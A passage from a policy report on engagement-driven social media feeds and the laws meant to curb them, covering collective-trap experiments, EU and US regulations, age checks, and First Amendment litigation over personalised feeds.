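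Users face a similar trap. As more conversation, news and entertainment passes through AI systems, people who avoid those systems miss out on more. Kulveit and colleagues foresee that people will need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

There may be ways out of the trap. Yglesias, who earns his living from subscriptions, doubts that a newsletter could support its writer as a guilty pleasure, because subscribers have to decide deliberately to pay. Restraint may also reduce engagement only slightly, as it did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, though even a small loss might hurt a company in a real market. Jarvis predicted in 2022 that younger users would leave toxic platforms for gentler ones and force the older companies to change or collapse. But one of the newer apps he cited was TikTok, which also relies on an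 engagement feed, so users can leave a company without escaping such feeds.

Competition connects the moral complaint to a case for law. Yglesias appeals mainly to the consciences of Meta's engineers, who he thinks should feel guilty about work that makes others feel guilty. One reader commented on the column that scolding cannot overcome competition between companies but clear laws could. In the two-platform example, a rule binding both platforms would return each to earning 10.

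The same reasoning also casts doubt on regulation. Christiano expects countries that restrain AI to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will mostly be stopgaps, since the more value a limit sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. Protective regulation therefore makes sense only if governments can resist competitive pressures that companies can't escape. That is plausible for feeds. A country that bans autoplay gives up some advertising revenue but no obvious military advantage, while keeping AI out of its factories and army may mean giving up a great deal. Companies will still fight such rules, and Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019.

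### Novels, television and advertising

Critics once warned that novels would corrupt young readers, television would make viewers passive and advertising would make people want things they did not need. Williams quotes Aldous Huxley on humanity's "almost infinite appetite for distractions", a complaint decades older than the news feed. Societies survived all these media, so some initial doubt about the next warning is reasonable.

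How much doubt earlier alarms cast on the current one depends on whether they were false, and some were not. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping public attitudes and government policy. Cal Newport, in *Are We Too Concerned About Social Media?*, argues that having worried about similar things before does not mean we are wrong to worry now. He suggests moderation for Netflix, which he likens to processed food, but calls TikTok "a digital bag of Doritos" that it may be best not to open at all. Freddie deBoer (2025), in *Sometimes Things Get Worse*, agrees with Yglesias that it is plainly destructive for short videos to fill more and more of people's waking hours. The people who now judge that television and advertising did little harm were raised on both. If media can change what people want, their judgment is less reassuring than it sounds, though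 that is not evidence of harm.

Fears go in and out of fashion, so they are also a poor guide. The New Atlantis writer observed in 2021 that the revolt of the machines had become a joke and that people feared online mobs instead. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records Harari warning an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent that can learn and decide for itself. His essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*, bases a similar warning on AI's ability to generate language.

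Those who take the danger seriously reply that older media did not learn from each user. A novel has the same words for every reader and a television channel broadcasts the same schedule to everyone, while a feed adjusts to each person's reactions as they scroll. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that the printing press, the video camera and web analytics all changed culture, but people still had to create and spread it, whereas AI could replace them in both roles.

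Salespeople and preachers have always watched their listeners and adjusted, and television executives learned from ratings. Feeds are new in that they combine individual adjustment with an audience of billions and a record of every reaction. But Narayanan found that platforms predict individuals rather badly and owe most of their power to patterns across many users. In that respect a feed resembles a very fast ratings system, so the contrast with television is weaker than it first appears. The reply shows that television's record is an unreliable guide to feeds, but not that feeds are worse.

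### Acting before the harm is proved

Harari wants action before AI's influence becomes entrenched, according to the OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026), an AI-generated summary that describes the risks as speculative. Williams also rejects waiting for the industry to reform, along with telling users to adapt, teaching them media literacy and advising them to unplug. He calls for a "freedom of attention" that he traces to John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty of thought.

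This kind of urgency is justified only if the danger is serious and waiting would be worse than acting, which depends largely on whether a society can undo the harm later. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of serious harm is 20%, that permanent harm would mean a loss of 100 units and that a law would mean a loss of 10. The government can pass the law now, or wait five years for proof and pass it only if the harm is real.

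| Situation | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of harm cost 15, and a law then ends it | 10 | 20% × (15 + 10) = 5 |
| After five years the harm is permanent | 10 | 20% × 100 = 20 |
| After five years the harm is permanent, but the law prevents only a quarter of it | 10 + (20% × 75) = 25 | 20% × 100 = 20 |

With an effective law, acting early is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 40% if the harm is reversible, or 10% if it is irreversible, so irreversibility justifies acting on much weaker evidence. Someone who thought each of the four predictions was only 60% likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all four are true at 13%, which is still enough to justify acting if the harm is irreversible. But the bottom row shows that someone can fully accept the danger and still reject a particular law because it would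 do too little to justify its drawbacks.

Wiener warned about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene in time. Today's feeds do not look strictly irreversible, because a platform can change its ranking weights whenever it likes. But Clarke lists five ways in which a harmful use of AI could still become permanent: short-term incentives, lobbying by those who profit, honest uncertainty about whether it is harmful, dependence on the systems and resistance by the systems themselves. Clarke compares this to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, and each chief needed guns to keep up with the others, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

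Incentives, lobbying and uncertainty all apply to feeds, but by Clarke's account these mainly delay a correction. Dependence applies in part. Marichal cites a 2024 Pew study in which 54% of people sometimes or often got news from social media, though most of them could presumably get it elsewhere. Resistance does not apply, since a ranking formula does not prevent engineers from replacing it. A better argument that the harm could be permanent is based on its effects on people. If Williams is right that these technologies can hinder the development of the will, a child who grows up without learning to direct their own attention may not develop that ability even after the law changes.

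Waiting is also less useful if users cannot recognise how the algorithms have changed them, because another five years of satisfaction surveys would then provide very little evidence. This favours acting now, but it also means that surveys could not show whether the law had worked. A government that acts early would need some other test, such as introducing the rule in one region first and comparing that region with the rest.

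Laws can also do lasting damage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state protects citizens by deciding what cultural expression is acceptable, it gains unprecedented power over how they understand the world and becomes less accountable to them. Someone who fears for human agency could therefore support a ban on autoplay but oppose a law that let officials decide which posts people see.

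## The case for protective law and the laws it has produced

The case for a protective law can start with someone using a feed today, without a forecast about future AI. TikTok may hold a record of that person's reactions to half a million videos, while the person knows little about how the ranking works and never sees the videos it passed over. A company can also test designs on millions of people, who have no way to run a comparable test on the company. Users also can't tell which swipe will bring something they enjoy. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, compares this uncertainty to a slot machine's, because people are more likely to repeat an action when its rewards are unpredictable.

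The company also has a reason to use this advantage, because it sells users' attention to advertisers. Governments already intervene where customers know much less than sellers. For example, they inspect restaurant kitchens because diners cannot do so themselves.

An obvious reply is that anyone who dislikes the bargain can delete the app. But deleting it can be costly when everybody else stays.

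### The cost of leaving alone

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured that cost in experiments with more than 1,000 students at US colleges. They asked about TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September. The experiments used real money, and the payment rules made an honest answer the best strategy, because students who exaggerated their price risked missing a payment they would have gladly accepted.

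The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much students would need if all the other participants at their university were being paid to leave too. Finally, they asked whether students would want to be paid, or would themselves pay, to have every participant's account deactivated at once, including their own. They promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

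| Active users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave if the other participants were leaving | $40 | $36 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 64% | 48% |

Students without an account would pay even more to get the others off, $67 on average for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

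The table below combines the TikTok averages to give a rough picture of the choice a user faces, with the value of everyone leaving set at zero.

| | Other students stay | Other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| The student stays | -$28 | $40 |
| The student leaves | -$87 | $0 |

The average student is better off staying whatever the others do, by $59 if the others stay and $40 if they leave. Yet the same student would be $28 better off if everyone left than if everyone stayed. Competing platforms face the same kind of problem when each adopts an engagement feed because its rival might. The table also suggests that a pledge among friends to quit together would be fragile, because the average student would want to come back once the others had gone. A binding rule would not depend on everyone keeping a promise. However, about 30% of users placed no positive value on keeping their account once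 the others were leaving.

To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, which people can do without and not feel left out. Students still valued those apps when everyone would lose them. Active users of TikTok or Instagram who would rather live without it most often said they used it because they feared missing out. Students put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would go ahead at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely were more in favor of everyone leaving. The version that Bursztyn and colleagues published in the American Economic Review in December 2025 reports the same overall pattern, with students gaining from the platforms by the standard measure but losing once the measure includes the effect on people who stay off.

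This is a serious problem for anyone who treats use as proof of benefit. A student who wants $59 to give up TikTok seems to benefit from it, but may wish that it did not exist. The trap does not depend on weak self-control or on feeds changing anyone's preferences.

However, it supports some laws better than others. The experiment covered only college students and a four-week break from the platforms. About a third of active TikTok users and half of active Instagram users did not want everyone to leave, so closing the platforms would help some users at the expense of others. The questions were also about whole platforms rather than individual features. A user who turns off autoplay stays in touch with friends and loses nothing by doing it alone, so the case for rules on features must rest mainly on the imbalance of knowledge and on how hard people find it to stop.

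### What the laws act on

Protective laws can restrict access to a service, restrict its features, restrict how it ranks content or make its owner liable for harm. Some do several of these.

| Measure | Acts on | Protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's age limit | Access | Under-16s | In force since December 2025 |
| UK age limit | Access | Under-16s | Announced, due in June 2027 |
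| France's age limit | Access | Under-15s | Passed by parliament, due in 2027 |
| EU KIDS Act | Access, features, ranking | Minors | Proposal |
| EU Digital Services Act | Features, ranking | Adults and minors | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Features, ranking | Adults and minors | In force since February 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Features | Adults, with stricter rules for minors | Proposal |
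| California's SB 976 | Ranking, notifications | Minors | Partly in force, with age checks due in 2027 |
| Los Angeles verdict | Liability | People who can prove injury | Jury verdict of March 2026 |
| Meta's settlement with US states | Liability, features | Minors | Agreed in September 2026 |

### Age limits

An age limit is the kind of law that best fits the collective trap, because a girl misses much less by staying off Instagram if none of her classmates are allowed to use it.

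Australia was the first country to adopt a minimum age for social media. It bars under-16s from platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and Reddit, according to the Emirati newspaper The National, and it added the app Lemon8 after many young people moved there. The British government announced a minimum age of 16 in June 2026. France's parliament approved a minimum age of 15 in July, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to enforce it by September, according to the South African newspaper The Citizen. The National later gave 2027 as the starting date.

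The EU may soon replace the French rule. In September 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would make 15 the age at which children across the EU can open social media accounts on their own. Under the proposal, as described in National Law Review's *The EU KIDS Act*, children under 13 could not have accounts, though they could use video services made for young children through a parent's account. At 13 and 14, a parent or guardian could set up an account for them that allowed at most one hour of use a day and required parental approval of new contacts. Because the hourly limit would also apply to a child's friends of the same age, the child would miss less by being offline.

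These laws protect only children, but they also affect adults. Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have six months to work out which existing users are under 15, and would have to disable any account if they could not confirm its owner's age. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), the Commission says its age-verification app can check ages without keeping identity documents or biometric data. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a text, and the proposal sets no deadline for agreement.

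An age limit does not change the feed, so a teenager who reaches the minimum age gets the same autoplay and ranking. For this reason, Kerry Moscogiuri of Amnesty International UK called the British ban the "right diagnosis but the wrong prescription" and argued that governments should make the companies change their products.

### Features under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. As Isola explains, Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must identify the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and take effective steps to reduce them.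 Article 34 does not name addictive design among these risks, but Isola argues that the wellbeing category covers it.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, the Commission relied on the duties to assess and reduce risk. It objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that the parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender system.

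The Commission reached much the same view of Meta on 10 July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Both sets of findings concern adults as well as minors.

Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called them "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. According to Radio Svoboda, a Meta spokesman said the Commission had not properly considered the company's steps to protect teenagers, such as the special accounts Instagram introduced for them in 2024.

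The companies' own risk reports give the Commission some support. Isola found that Meta did not treat wellbeing as a separate area of risk, reasoning that it was relevant to every area, and never analysed the effects of engagement-driven features. TikTok's first report, in 2023, did not mention excessive use. In 2024, after the Commission had opened its investigation, TikTok added a category for online wellbeing and listed a default 60-minute screen-time setting for minors among its safeguards. The legal duty seems to have changed what TikTok assessed. This does not show that it changed how long people spend on the app, and the Commission thinks the safeguards do little.

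The findings are preliminary, so neither company has to change anything yet. Each can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission could then fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion. Fines under the Act have so far been much smaller, including €120 million for X and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu.

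The Commission could also lose in court. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable. The Act requires effective safeguards but leaves companies to propose them, so judges may have to decide how far the Commission can go in demanding a particular design.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a more direct ban. It prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, whether through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. The distortion can be an aim or an effect, so the ban could apply to software that learns to influence users without anyone intending it, though the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument. A regulator would also have to show significant harm, actual or likely. A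 feed that keeps someone up late would probably escape the ban, but one that steered a vulnerable user towards self-harm might not.

### Off by default or an off switch

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's general law on unfair commercial practices and apply to games, streaming services and shops as well as social media.

Early accounts of its rules on addictive design differ from later ones. In April 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in The Korea Herald that the planned law would turn infinite scroll and similar features off by default. Instagram users who wanted their endless feed back would have to turn it on in their settings. The November proposal works the other way round for adults. The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) summarises Article 17(1), which would make companies let adults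 switch off four kinds of feature:

- autoplay and other continuous content without regular stopping points
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for using a service at set times or more often
- features that simulate personal relationships

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let users turn certain features off, which National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* calls "an opt-out rather than a ban". *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a summary from 4 December by the law firm Kennedy van der Laan, also describes this right. Only minors would be free of the features automatically.

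Olson was describing a law that the Commission was still drafting. The Commission may have weakened its plan, or Olson may have described an option it never settled on. The column warned that lobbying could dilute the law until it covered only children. It cited a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that about 83% of nearly 100 meetings on the law were with industry representatives. This is evidence that companies had plenty of access, but not that they caused any weakening of the plan.

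The choice of default could matter more than the list of features. Suppose only 10% of users ever change the autoplay setting. If autoplay is on by default, a right to switch it off protects at most 10% of them, whereas if it is off by default, 90% will go without it. Leaving the setting alone doesn't show what people want in either case, since they may never have thought about it. Settings can also be hard to reach. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of privacy and safety settings for teenagers, found that deleting an Instagram account took 13 clicks across 11 screens.

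The Commission's own findings suggest that an opt-out would be weak protection for adults. It faulted TikTok for relying on tools that users could easily dismiss, and it wants Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. If it wins the Meta case, adults on Instagram could get stronger protection from the existing Digital Services Act than the new law would give them. Some members of the European Parliament want to change the proposal. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called the opt-out a "historic mistake", and the Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

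In other respects the proposal would make the law easier to enforce. Authorities would not have to prove that a feature was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions, because failing to offer the switch would be unfair in itself. They would still have to show that the company intended the design to encourage "compulsive or excessive" use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The proposal does not define those words. The National Law Review suggests that a company's own records may be enough to show this, since a company that tested and refined a feature to increase time spent would find it hard to call the effect unforeseeable. A court or regulator could demand evidence about how a feature works and affects people, and could hold a refusal against the company, which would remove some of the company's advantage in knowledge.

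### Who has to prove what

For children, the KIDS Act would go further and ban features designed to encourage compulsive use. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues DSA Guidance On Protecting Children Online* describes the Commission's 2025 guidance, which recommended that platforms turn off by default for minors autoplay, push notifications and "streaks", which reward daily contact. The act would make such protections binding.

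It would also reverse the burden of proof by requiring very large platforms to show that their services are safe for children. They would have to submit a plan to independent auditors before introducing a relevant service or feature. This would make it easier to act before the harm is fully proved. The company holds the data and can run the experiments, so it can test a feature at much lower cost than a regulator can. But nobody can prove that a feature will never harm any child, so the rule's strictness would depend on what evidence the auditors accepted.

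The change could also save time. The Commission took two years after opening its TikTok investigation to issue preliminary findings on addictive design, and nearly 26 months in Meta's case. Under the KIDS Act, it would have to send preliminary findings within 30 days of opening proceedings and would aim to decide within 90.

### Ranking

On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission addressed how TikTok chooses which videos to show, which switching off autoplay does not change. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. This feedback loop can turn a slight preference for cookery into a strong one, but the Commission is concerned about users who linger on videos about sadness, isolation or body image. It considers the resulting "rabbit holes" harmful to mental health, especially for minors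 and vulnerable adults. The finding concerns how TikTok assesses and reduces this risk, and is preliminary, like the others.

The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to offer every user at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling. For minors, the KIDS Act would require recommender systems to prioritize what the user explicitly asks for and to turn off recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, such as watch time, by default. In effect, the law would rank a child's stated preferences above their revealed ones. If a boy asks for football but keeps pausing over videos of fights, the system would show him football.

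A California law, SB 976, uses a cruder test. It forbids companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent, and defines such a feed as one that uses information from or about the user to choose what to show. That covers nearly any personalised feed, including one designed to serve a child's considered interests. The law also bars notifications during school hours and after midnight unless a parent agrees. According to Mondaq's *California Attorney General Seeks Public Comment On New Legislation To Protect Minors*, the rules on feeds took effect in February 2025 for users a company knows to be minors. From 2027, a company must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before showing them such a feed.

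Many other American states have passed laws to protect minors online, and several of these laws face challenges in court. National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* reports that Congress considered such laws in 2026 but passed none.

### Liability

A government can also leave the design to the company and make it pay for the harm. Suppose autoplay earns a company $5 a year from each teenager but costs it an average of $7 in damages. The company then makes more money by turning autoplay off, and no official has to decide whether autoplay is acceptable.

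In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for the addictive design of their platforms. Olson writes that the trial focused on autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms. The focus on design mattered because US federal law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post.

Olson goes further and says the trial established that the features were deliberate and known to cause harm. A verdict settles such questions only between the parties to the case and does not bind other courts. It also cannot show how often feeds harm people, because a jury decides whether a company is responsible for a particular injury. An award of damages does not require a company to redesign anything, although the company may do so to avoid more lawsuits.

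Meta's settlement in September 2026 covers far more people. The company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, Washington, DC, and several territories that its platforms were addictive for children. It also accepted default time limits and safer default settings, according to Mondaq's *EU Kids Act*. The Commission is still trying to obtain these changes in Europe. But the settlement ended the dispute before a court ruled on the claims, so it did not establish that Meta's design had harmed children or broken the law. It also binds only Meta, so teenagers could shift some of their time from Instagram to competing platforms.

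Liability also depends on somebody recognising an injury and bringing a claim. It suits a family that can point to a child's lost sleep or depression, but would do little for Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, who has no complaint.

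## The case that bans and design rules are blunt instruments

A protective law is blunt if it restricts a lot of harmless use, misses a lot of harmful use or leaves the cause of the harm in place. A ban on personalised feeds for teenagers takes chess recommendations away from a boy who enjoys them in moderation. A girl who lies about her age can still keep watching until three in the morning. The ban also leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone old enough to use it.

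Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers use a feed in a way that harms them, and a law leads half of the 1,000 to stop. If harmed and unharmed teenagers comply at the same rate, the law helps 100 and takes something useful from 400. It does more good than harm only if each of the 100 gains more than four times as much as each of the 400 loses. If the harmed teenagers are the heaviest users and are better at evading the law, so that only 50 of them stop, each of the 50 would have to gain more than eight times as much as each of the 400 loses. Some blunt laws easily pass this test, such as speed limits, which few people want to abolish even though they slow down careful drivers as well as reckless ones.

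Critics who call these laws blunt want different things. Meta, Google, TikTok and the trade group NetChoice want courts to strike the laws down, while others want governments to regulate more, or more precisely. In Internet Policy Review's *We are giving Big Tech what they want*, the researcher Estelle Clements argues that age limits suit technology companies because they look like firm action but leave the companies in charge of age checks, algorithms and design. Evidence that an age limit works badly supports both positions, so it cannot show whether to repeal the limit or add to it.

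### What personalisation is worth

The most direct drawback of banning personalised feeds is that people find less that they like. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers, run from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender system it started with, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time. Subscribers with the improved system watched more and relied more on recommendations. Their viewing also moved away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, though hardly at all towards the most obscure ones.

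The researchers attribute this shift to how much evidence a recommender system has about what a user would like. Suppose a woman would most enjoy a Danish crime series that relatively few subscribers have watched. If the system has only weak evidence of this, it recommends a current hit instead, and she may watch nothing. A better system can work out from the same data that she would like the crime series. If social media feeds work in a similar way, a law that stops them from using information about the user would push them towards showing whatever is generally popular.

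However, the experiment compared newer personalisation with slightly older personalisation, so it does not measure the loss from having none. All six authors worked at Netflix, and they define engagement as the amount people watch, the measure that critics of engagement feeds object to. People might watch more because the recommendations suit them better or because they stay up later. Aridor and colleagues note that, in their model, better recommendations could lower the average quality of matches, because they also draw in people who would otherwise have watched nothing and may not much enjoy what they watch.

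The American feed laws also take away less than the word "ban" suggests. Under California's SB 976, a teenager without a parent's consent can still search for videos and see posts from creators they have expressly asked for. The chess player can still follow ten chess channels, but his feed can't use his viewing history to recommend an eleventh that he has never heard of.

### Free speech and the American feed laws

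In the United States, opponents rely mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts it disapproves of as the platform's own expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. The Court left open whether the First Amendment also protects an algorithm that responds only to how users behave.

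The outcome of the litigation over SB 976 depends on that question. NetChoice first challenged the law in 2024, and a federal court in California blocked its default limits on notifications at certain hours but not its limits on feeds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, also refused to block the feed rules, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). EPIC, a privacy group, had filed briefs supporting the law. The judges reasoned that some feeds express a platform's message while others reflect users' revealed preferences, so a court has to examine each feed separately.

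Meta, Google and TikTok then sued individually. Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend the feed rules while the cases continue, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026). He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". YouTube expresses a view when it bans posts that promote voter suppression, but nobody at the company has decided that cats are good when it shows somebody a series of cat videos. The companies argued that their employees choose the algorithm's objective, such as maximising engagement. Davila held that this choice conveys no message, because the algorithm then determines what counts as interesting.

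The comparison of a feed to a mirror is open to doubt, because a platform with the same users and posts but different ranking weights would produce a different feed. The feed therefore reflects the company's choices as well as the user's behaviour. Those choices do not make the feed a message, since a shop also makes a choice when it puts sweets beside the till, without expressing a message by doing so.

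The mirror comparison is awkward for supporters of the law too. In an October brief quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026), the state's attorney general argued that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". A feed could be habit-forming and still resemble a mirror if it reflected a boy's impulses so well that he found it hard to stop watching, though the comparison would fail if the feed changed what he wanted.

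Some opponents care more about the audience's rights than the companies'. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation filed a brief arguing that SB 976 violates teenagers' own right to receive what other people post (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the August ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answered that minors can still search. That helps teenagers who know what to look for, but YouTube holds 20 billion videos, and recommendations are partly meant to show people things they would not have thought to search for.

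The ruling does not show that SB 976 is well aimed. Davila found that the companies had not shown that the restriction probably affected protected speech, so California never had to justify it by proving that feeds harm minors or that a narrower law would fail. Davila also noted that later evidence could show that the feed rules are unconstitutional.

The companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the rules, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026), and California responded in its October brief.

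California has adopted a stricter law, AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It bars platforms from giving under-16s personalised feeds or autoplay, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Under-16s may keep their accounts without those features. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, relying on the First Amendment and on the federal law that protects platforms from most claims over users' posts. *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the state told a federal judge on 3 December that it would not delay the law voluntarily and that the companies had waited too long to sue.

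New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2024, resembles SB 976. The state published the detailed rules on 28 July 2026. The Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act*, links personalised feeds and night-time notifications to depression, anxiety, and eating and sleep disorders. NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block the rules before they take effect, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

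| Law | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Personalised feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent | State may enforce the feed rules; companies have appealed; age-check duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1709 | Personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s | Due on 1 January 2027; Meta, Google and TikTok have sued |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds and notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. for under-18s without a parent's consent | Due on 25 January 2027; NetChoice has sued |

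Free-speech objections have had more success in France. Silberling reports in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law* that France's top court struck down the country's age limit over concerns about free expression. If so, the law will not start in 2027, contrary to The National's report.

### Precise about harm or clear about duties

A legislator could try to avoid bluntness by banning only harmful designs, but a court may find such a ban too vague to enforce. California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code restricts uses of personal data that could harm children's health or wellbeing. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of an order blocking the code, but it found this restriction too vague, as reported in CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*. The court reached the same conclusion about a rule against using "dark patterns", designs that undermine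 a user's choices, to collect such data.

In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) explains that the judges could not tell when effects such as lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings became harmful. Johnson, who filed a brief for the charity Common Sense Media supporting the code, concludes that careful drafting can help a law survive, because the court accepted the code's definition of covered businesses as those "likely to be accessed by children".

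SB 976 avoids most of the vagueness because its test is whether a feed uses information about the user, which an engineer can determine. But the test gives the same result for a feed that recommends chess lessons and one that recommends extreme diets. The feed laws are blunt partly because they tell companies clearly what to do. A regulator can be more precise by judging each platform's design individually, as the European Commission does under the Digital Services Act, but such investigations are slow.

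### Age checks and privacy

To treat children differently, a platform has to check the age of all its users, including adults. Silberling reports that Rindala Alajaji of the EFF told reporters AB 1709 would force platforms to collect more information from every user and make it harder to stay anonymous. Clements similarly worries that age limits may give more biometric data and official records to companies that have already proved untrustworthy.

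Age checks also make mistakes. If a method wrongly classed 5% of adults as minors, then on a platform with 10 million adult users, 500,000 would lose their personalised feed until they offered better proof of age. If half of teenagers evade the law, it may do half as much good, but adults still have to go through the same checks.

New York's rules show how a government can reduce the problem. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*, a platform must offer at least one age check certified by an approved third party, and if it accepts government identity documents it must also offer an alternative. It may use the information it collects only for the check, and must delete it immediately unless another law requires the platform to keep it. Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark* (2026) describes three kinds of check. A platform can estimate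 age from a selfie or voice recording, infer it from existing information such as past activity, or verify it with official identification. Past activity might be enough for someone who has used the same account for 20 years.

These safeguards depend on companies obeying them, and a user cannot easily check whether a company has deleted a selfie. But a user who refuses an age check also loses less under a feed law than under an age limit. In New York, a platform must still offer its available content, without the personalised feed, to a minor whose parents have not consented. An adult who declined to prove their age could presumably use the same version, whereas an age limit would deny them an account.

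### Who decides for a family

Google argues that "parents are best positioned to make the right decisions for their families". Unlike legislators, parents know whether their daughter uses YouTube to learn the guitar or to avoid sleep. The company notes that YouTube already turns autoplay off by default for minors and that parents can block its short videos altogether.

SB 976 and the New York act leave the final decision to parents but change what happens if a parent does nothing. In California, platforms must also give parents a way to limit their child's time on a personalised feed, set to one hour a day unless the parent changes it. In New York, the platform must first ask the minor for permission to contact a parent, so a teenager who doesn't want to ask a hostile parent can keep the account but without the personalised feed. Many parents may never respond, so a lot of families will end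 up with the state's default, just as they now end up with the company's.

AB 1709 is harder to defend on this ground because it bars the features for under-16s, which the companies say overrides parents' choices. The best reply draws on the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured among students. A mother who keeps her son off TikTok while his friends stay on it puts him at a social disadvantage, so she is less free to refuse than she appears. A common rule would give her an option she cannot create alone. But the trap is a better argument for limiting accounts than for limiting autoplay.

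For adults, the objection is stronger against removing a feature than against changing its default, because someone who wants infinite scroll can still decide to turn it back on. The discussion of paternalism later in this report covers whether a government may go further and protect adults from their own choices.

### Moving to other services

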